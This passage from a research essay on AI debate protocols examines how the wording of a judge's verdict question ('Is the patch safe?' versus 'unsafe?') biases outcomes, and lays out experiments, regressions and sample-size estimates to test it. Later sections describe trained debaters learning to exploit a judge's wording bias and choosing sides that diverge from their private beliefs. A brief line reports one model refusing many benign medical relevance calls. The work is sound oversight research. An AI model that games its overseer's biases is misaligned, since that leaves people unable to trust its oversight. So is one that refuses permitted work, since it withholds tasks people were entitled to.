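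The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the wording of the verdict question could have little effect. But the judge, GPT-4o-mini, also did little checking. It accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, even though more than a third of its verdicts were wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are cooperating honestly, which debate was meant to avoid assuming. The method's advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which did about three points better with debate.

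### Prompting the judge to reverse the question

The judge can also try to correct its own bias. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) has a model answer a question, consider the same question in the opposite framing, write guidelines for a fair answer, and then revise its first response. A patch judge would answer "Is the patch safe?", consider "Is it unsafe?", and check that the same evidence and standard lead to the same verdict.

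Eight small models gave answers about twice as biased when questions about social stereotypes were framed negatively as when they were framed positively. One prompt-based debiasing method reduced the gap between framings by 92% and overall bias by 93%. Some other debiasing prompts reduced overall bias but widened the gap, so a general instruction to be fair could make a judge more sensitive to wording.

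This success may not carry over to debate. The questions lacked the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was always "Unknown" under either framing. A model could close the gap by learning not to guess, but a debate judge usually has to choose a side. The judge's first answer also remains in its context when it considers the reversed question. It may repeat that answer to stay consistent, so that the original wording still decides the verdict. Separate calls avoid this and take no more compute than the several steps that Lim and colleagues use.

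### Comparing the designs

| Design | Removes | Leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named answers | The pull of "yes" and "no" | Associations of the labels, order, words repeated from the question | Almost none |
| Both polarities | Any pull towards "yes" that is equally strong both ways | Unequal pulls, differences in meaning | Two verdicts per debate, plus any escalation |
| Random sides and order, simultaneous turns, swapped transcripts | Advantages of a role or place in the order | The favoured answer | Slower replies, second judging |
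| Ratings or free text | Fixed answer words and letters | The claim in the question, order | A cut-off, or a model to read the answers |
| Jury with mixed wordings | The bias of a shared question | Other biases that the jurors share | Several jurors |
| Contested wording and cross-examination | Ambiguous terms, conflicting standards | Pulls of words and order | Extra rounds and copies of the debaters |
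| Prompt to reverse the question | Possibly some of the wording effect | The influence of the first answer | Several steps per verdict |

For most protocols, the best starting point is to define both answers clearly, then ask the judge the question in both polarities, in separate calls. The definition has to come first because it makes the two questions opposites. If the developers can collect only one verdict, naming both answers in the question is a good alternative, as long as they randomise the order.

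If a judge already votes several times, balancing may require no extra votes. Kenton and colleagues took eight votes on each of Alice's solutions. Two polarities and two option orders make four versions of a question, so each version could have had two of the eight votes. If the judge votes only once per debate, developers can pick a version at random. The wording then favors neither side on average, although it still affects which debates each side wins.

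## How to test for wording bias in a debate protocol

Asking the verdict question both ways costs little, but developers would still want to know how much the wording affects their own judge. UK AISI has called for tests of small changes to oversight protocols, and any of three experiments could test a change in wording. The cheapest is to take finished debates and change only the question the judge answers. A more expensive experiment also shows the new question to the debaters, who may then argue differently. The most expensive is to train debaters under each wording and compare what they learn.

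It makes sense to start with finished debates. If rewording the question barely changes the judge's verdicts on them, trained debaters would have little bias to exploit, and the more expensive experiments would be harder to justify.

### Changing only the question

Elasky and colleagues used this method to test the effect of removing four instructions from the judge's prompt. They kept every speech and repeated only the judging. The smaller judge's scores in debate hardly changed, even when it saw only the critic's opening statement, so one opposing speech was enough to make it less dependent on those instructions than it was in consultancy. The researchers have released their prompts and saved outputs, so anyone could test polarity on their 976 programming problems, paying only for the judge's calls.

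The experiment needs questions with known answers. For patches, researchers could take a sound change and plant a flaw in a copy. A working exploit proves that the copy is unsafe, but researchers can't be as sure that the original is safe. Programming problems with hidden tests work better because "Does the program pass every test?" and "Does the program fail at least one test?" are exact opposites. The tests may still be wrong, though. Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between tests and specifications in one benchmark when debaters exposed them.

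Half of the patches should be safe and half unsafe, and judges should assess every patch under each of these questions:

- Is it more likely than not that the patch is safe? Answer yes or no.
- Is it more likely than not that the patch is unsafe? Answer yes or no.
- Which statement is more likely to be correct, "The patch is safe" or "The patch is unsafe"?

All three prompts include the same definition of "safe". Under each polarity, "yes" is then the correct answer to half of the yes-or-no questions. The third question is a neutral control in which neither debater needs a "yes".

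Researchers should also show each debate with the defender first and with the objector first, which makes six versions. This requires the debaters to write at the same time. For AI judges, researchers should also present the answer options in both orders, as in Huang's crossed design. Otherwise, a preference for the last option could be mistaken for a preference for "no".

In their speeches, debaters must not tell the judge to answer "yes" or "no". Carro and colleagues' prompts would work well because they instruct each debater to persuade the judge that an assigned statement is correct, and they never mention a yes-or-no question.

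A test of whether argument helps should include some judges who see the patch and the question but no debate. Carro and colleagues questioned the same judges before and after each debate. Separate judges are better for testing wording, because someone who has already said that a patch isn't unsafe may want to stand by that answer.

Each human judge should read one debate and answer one question, as in Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment. They also took precautions that would be useful here. Participants did a practice round, had to spend a minimum time on each speech, and answered a comprehension question afterwards. The researchers excluded 31 of the 400 participants for failing that check or reading faster than 400 words a minute.

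### The analysis

Liu and colleagues analysed their verdicts with a logistic regression, which needs only one more term to suit this experiment:

logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX + γT.

The logit of a probability is its log-odds. Let A be the defender. Let X be +1 if "yes" favours A, −1 if "yes" favours B, and 0 for the neutral question. Let T be +1 if A is correct and −1 if B is correct.

The coefficient β measures how far the wording moves the judge, and corresponds to δ in the threshold model. It is positive when the wording helps the debater who needs a "yes" and negative when it helps the debater who needs a "no". The coefficient γ measures how strongly the judge responds to the truth, and corresponds to d. If γ is zero, the judge does no better than chance. The term α measures any lean towards the defender that is the same under all three questions.

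With the values used earlier (α = 0, β = 0.4 and γ = 1), the defender would win this often:

| Question | X | Patch is safe | Patch is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | +1 | 80% | 35% |
| Which statement is correct? | 0 | 73% | 27% |
| Is it unsafe? | −1 | 65% | 20% |

Researchers test whether β could be zero by fitting the regression with and without βX and comparing how well the two versions explain the verdicts. Speaking order needs its own term, coded +1 when A speaks first and −1 when A speaks second.

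The regression should include T even though X and T are unrelated by design. Suppose β is 0.4 and the debates are fairly clear, with γ = 2. Averaged over safe and unsafe patches, the defender wins 54% of the time under "Is it safe?" and 46% under "Is it unsafe?" Without T, the estimate of β from these figures would be only 0.17. A low estimate could then mean either that the judge resists the wording or that the judge's decisions are usually easy.

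The equation assumes that the neutral question lies halfway between the other two in log-odds. Adding a separate term for the neutral question tests this assumption. If the verdicts under "Is it safe?" are much further from those under the neutral question than the verdicts under "Is it unsafe?" are, averaging both polarities would leave some of the bias.

It also assumes that wording moves the judge equally on safe and unsafe patches. Adding the product of X and T tests whether the judge is worse at telling the two apart under one wording, as would happen if people missed the "un" in "unsafe".

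### Whether argument shrinks the effect

To compare judges who read a debate with judges who didn't, let D be 1 with a debate and 0 without one:

logit P(judge picks A) = α + βX + γT + D(α′ + β′X + γ′T).

Now β is the effect of wording without a debate, and β + β′ is the effect with one. If β is 0.4 and β′ is −0.3, reading the arguments reduces the effect of wording by three quarters, to 0.1.

Percentages alone could be misleading. Suppose judges without a debate can only guess, so γ is 0, while judges with a debate have a γ + γ′ of 2. If the pull of the wording stays at 0.4 for both groups, the gap between the two polarities still falls from 20 points to 8.5. The debate has made the cases clearer without making judges less susceptible to the wording. Researchers should therefore report both the change in percentage points and β′.

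### How many judgments the experiment needs

A small experiment could easily miss a wording effect. Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to detect a real effect of a given size 80% of the time, while accepting a 5% risk of finding an effect when there is none. For two independent groups with win rates near 50%, a gap of Δ between the wordings requires about 3.92 / Δ² judgments per wording:

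| Gap between the two wordings | Judgments per wording |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 1,570 |
| 8.6 points | about 530 |
| 10 points | about 390 |
| 17 points | about 135 |

The 8.6 points match the headline result of Liu and colleagues, which corresponds to a gap of about 17 points between "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?". A much smaller experiment would detect an effect as large as theirs. But wording is a subtler change than rewriting one side's speeches, so planning for a five-point effect would be prudent.

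A test with human judges would therefore need 3,140 people for the two yes-or-no questions. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50, plus $0.50 for a correct answer. At those rates, the judgments would cost between $14,000 and $16,000 before fees and exclusions. Adding the neutral question would raise the cost by half.

Showing that debate shrinks the effect is harder because it means comparing two gaps, each with its own random error. If the gap is ten points without a debate and five with one, researchers need about 3,140 judgments in each of four groups, or more than 12,500 in all. Most teams could afford that many only with AI judges.

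### Why AI judges need fewer debates

An AI judge can assess the same debate under both wordings, in separate calls. Some debates are easy for the defender to win and others hard, but this affects both calls and drops out when researchers subtract one result from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. The variance of the difference between two scores is

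Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

so the more the two scores rise and fall together, the smaller the error.

When judges give verdicts on the same debates under both wordings, the number of debates needed depends on how often the winner changes. If the wordings produce different winners in a share q of debates, detecting a gap of Δ between them takes about 7.85(q − Δ²) / Δ² debates. For a five-point gap, that is about 310 debates with two verdicts each if q = 10%, or about 620 if q = 20%. Independent groups would require 1,570 verdicts per wording.

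Asking the judge about the same debate many times is a poor substitute for adding debates. Repeats average out the judge's randomness, but they can't show whether the wording would matter as much in other debates. In an example of Miller's where the questions vary widely in difficulty, a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

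A hundred verdicts on one debate are not independent evidence, because anything peculiar to that debate affects all of them. An analysis that treats them as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is. Miller found that accounting for the grouping of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the margins of error from at most 18 dilemmas. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, along with all their paraphrases.

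Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero, which removes randomness by making the model always give its most likely answer, unless it will run that way in practice. At temperature zero, a judge that would otherwise say "yes" 51% of the time says it every time, so a slight lean can look decisive in close debates and have no visible effect in all the others. If the judge answers without reasoning first, researchers can instead record the probability it assigns to "yes".

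*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates sample sizes and can simulate cases in which the same items are hard for both models. It also corrects for multiple tests, which matters when testing many judges. With 20 unbiased judges and a 5% threshold, on average one will appear to show a wording effect by chance.

### Measuring the judge's own inconsistency first

A judge that changes its verdict after a rewording might also have changed it on a second run with the original wording. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a Qwen judge assessed 299 conversations twice, the second time with a prompt that asked for its reasoning before the verdict, and reached the same verdict on 92% of them. The paper compares this with the agreement between different judge models, which was 77% to 90%. A more useful comparison would be how often the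 judge agrees with itself when the prompt stays the same. If that rate is also 92%, the new prompt may not have affected the verdicts.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how much rewording a prompt changes an AI judge's verdicts. The current version of the benchmark, rebuilt since its first release in April 2026, has 880 items and results for 25 judges. Each judge sees an item under two wordings with the same meaning, and also sees identical prompts more than once. The researchers subtract the judge's agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 always agreed with itself on identical questions about factual accuracy, but agreed 95.6% of the time when the wording changed, a loss of 4.4 points.

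| Task | Possible answers | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a text | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is accurate | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Coherence stands out mostly because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", its loss fell to 7.4 points. They treat losses below two points as too small to matter, and only coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold after they allowed for similarities between models from the same company. Factual accuracy is the task most like a verdict on the patch, so a plausible guess for a judge without a debate is a loss of five or six points.

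A noisy judge can look less sensitive to wording than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran Haiku inside an agent harness, software that gave it the items in batches. Its agreement with itself on identical coherence prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 because of this noise. The researchers therefore don't interpret results for judges that agree with themselves less than 90% of the time. Developers should also test a judge in the same software that will run it during debates.

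Lost agreement can't replace β, however. If a judge sides with the defender with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected loss of agreement on that debate is (p − q)². With probabilities of 60% and 50%, the wording gives the defender a ten-point advantage, but agreement falls by only one point, which is below the two-point threshold. Lost agreement also doesn't show which side the wording favors. Agreement falls by the same amount whether a judge switches to the defender in 10% of debates or switches to the defender in 5% and to the objector in another 5%, but only the first pattern gives one side an advantage.

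### A polarity test that went wrong

An early version of JudgeSense contained a mistake that would be easy to repeat in a debate experiment. One of its five questions about factual accuracy was "Does this response contain factual errors?", where "yes" means the response is inaccurate. For the other four, such as "Is this factually correct?", "yes" means it is accurate. The scoring compared only the words "yes" and "no", so a judge that correctly said "yes" to one question and "no" to its opposite appeared to contradict itself.

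In that version, eight of the nine judges seemed to change their verdicts on about 37% of the pairs. Nearly all of these apparent changes came from the inverted question, which appeared in 50 of the original 125 pairs (40%). Mistral 7B looked the most consistent, at 29%. After the researchers corrected for polarity, the other eight judges were perfectly consistent and Mistral was the least consistent, changing its verdict on 12% of pairs. Mistral had presumably scored well before the correction because it sometimes repeated the same word when the meaning had changed, and a judge that always said "yes" would have had a perfect score.

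Bellibatlu and colleagues have withdrawn the data behind these figures, but they stand by the observation that alerted them to the problem, which is that nine models of different sizes from different companies had almost the same error rate. That would be unlikely unless the test itself produced the rate. A debate experiment can avoid the mistake by translating each answer into a winner before comparing answers, so that "yes" to "Is it safe?" and "no" to "Is it unsafe?" both count for the defender.

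The current benchmark solves the problem by dropping inverted questions altogether. All 20 of its questions have one polarity within each task, so its results show that judges are sensitive to paraphrase but not how they respond when "yes" and "no" are swapped. The benchmark's published code can translate inverted answers, but someone would have to write a new set of questions to use it.

Researchers should also count missing verdicts. In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the calls on relevance, where the passages were medical, while Haiku refused none. Debates about exploitable flaws in login software could also trigger refusals, perhaps more often under "Is it unsafe?" If refusal rates did differ, discarding the refusals would leave different debates under each wording, which could create or hide a gap between the verdicts. Researchers can report how far the result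 would move if every missing verdict had gone to the defender, and if every one had gone to the objector.

### What would count for and against an effect

Before collecting any verdicts, researchers should decide the largest wording effect they will ignore. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their two-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Suppose the threshold for the patch experiment is three points.

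A gap clearly larger than three points between "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" would suggest a wording effect, provided that two batches of identical prompts showed no such gap. The gap should also be in the same direction for safe and unsafe patches. If judges became less accurate about both kinds under "Is it unsafe?", misreading would be a better explanation than a lean towards "yes" or "no". If the gap reversed when the prompt said "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", the cause would be the order of the options.

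A null result rules out a wording effect of three points or more only if the whole confidence interval lies within three points of zero. With 1,570 people per wording and identical results in both groups, the 95% interval would run from about −3.5 to +3.5 points, which rules out a five-point effect but not a three-point one. Elasky and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the two pairs of models in which debate brought no measurable gain, concluding only that any gain was smaller than about three to five points.

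A null result means little if the experiment couldn't have detected a real effect. As a check, some judges could answer "Is it proven safe?" and "Is it proven unsafe?", which ought to produce more noes than the ordinary questions. If they don't, the judges may not be reading the question carefully, or the debates may be so one-sided that no wording could change the verdict. To avoid the second problem, the sample should include plenty of close debates.

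Researchers who test several judges should analyse each judge's results separately before averaging them. If one judge leans ten points towards "yes" and another leans ten points towards "no", the average lean is zero, but a developer will use only one of them, and that judge will still lean by ten points.

### Letting the debaters see the question

With fixed debates, the debaters can't respond to the wording. In the second experiment, researchers tell the debaters exactly what the judge will be asked and have them write new speeches, so each side can argue for the definition or standard of proof that helps its case.

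The clearest design varies the question the debaters see independently of the question the judge answers. Some debaters prepare for "Is it safe?" and others for "Is it unsafe?" Separate judges then assess each debate, some answering the first question and some the second. Comparing verdicts on the same speeches shows the direct effect of the wording on judges. Comparing verdicts on different speeches under the same judge's question shows how much the debaters' preparation changed the result. Debaters should not tell the judge which word to answer, because that instruction would make no sense to a judge who was given the other question.

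Suppose the gap between the wordings is 10 points when the debaters don't know what the judge will be asked. If it falls to 4 when they do know, they are helping to correct the bias. If it rises to 14, the favoured side is probably making better use of the wording than its opponent. Reading the speeches would help to explain either result, for example by counting how often each side defines "safe" or argues about the standard of proof, and how many words go to this instead of the evidence.

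Researchers could also warn some debaters that the judge tends to say "no". This would test whether debaters can argue a judge out of a bias once they know about it. If they can, earlier debaters may have failed to correct the bias because they hadn't noticed it.

This experiment takes more work because each debate needs new speeches before anyone can judge it, six of them in the format that Carro and colleagues used. The speeches also vary by chance. Two debates about the same patch may differ because one model happened to find a better argument, so researchers need several debates per patch under each question. They also need two batches of debates written for the same question, to measure how much the results vary when the wording stays the same.

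### Training debaters under each wording

The third experiment tests whether models learn to exploit the judge. Researchers would train one group of debaters with "Is it safe?", another with "Is it unsafe?", a third with a random choice between the two, and a fourth with the neutral question. The starting model, the patches, the judge and everything else would stay the same. Researchers should choose a judge that showed a clear wording effect on fixed debates.

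The test reveals more if each debater chooses which side to defend, because the threshold model predicts little difference between the groups when researchers assign sides at random. With the earlier figures, a debater trained on "Is it safe?" should learn to argue "safe" whenever it puts the probability of safety above 33%, and one trained on "Is it unsafe?" only when it puts that probability above 67%. Asking each debater for its probability in private, with no reward for the answer, would show whether its choices still matched its beliefs.

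Researchers could also let the models write subclaims for the judge to accept or reject, and count how often each side words them so that the answer the judge favours helps that side's case.

After training, all four groups should face the same tests. Judges with no known wording bias could assess their debates, and researchers could compare the positions the debaters chose with the true answers. Researchers could also swap the questions. If debaters trained under "Is it safe?" win much less often when the judge answers "Is it unsafe?", part of what they learned was specific to the wording.

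The number of training runs limits what this experiment can show. Two runs with the same wording can end differently by chance, and testing one run on a thousand debates doesn't measure that variation. If results typically vary between runs by two percentage points (one standard deviation), researchers would need at least four runs per wording to detect a difference of four points, and about 16 to detect a difference of two. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate training beat training with a single model by about two points at its peak, so an effect of wording on accuracy could well be too small to detect at a reasonable cost. Effects of wording are likely to appear sooner in the models' choices of side and phrasing.

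A separate run with a deliberately biased judge would make a null result easier to interpret. Researchers could add 1 to the judge's log-odds for every "yes" and check whether the debaters learn to seek that answer. If they don't, the training was probably too short or too weak to reveal a subtler bias. If they do, but debaters trained with the ordinary judge don't, the ordinary judge's bias is probably too small to matter over that amount of training.
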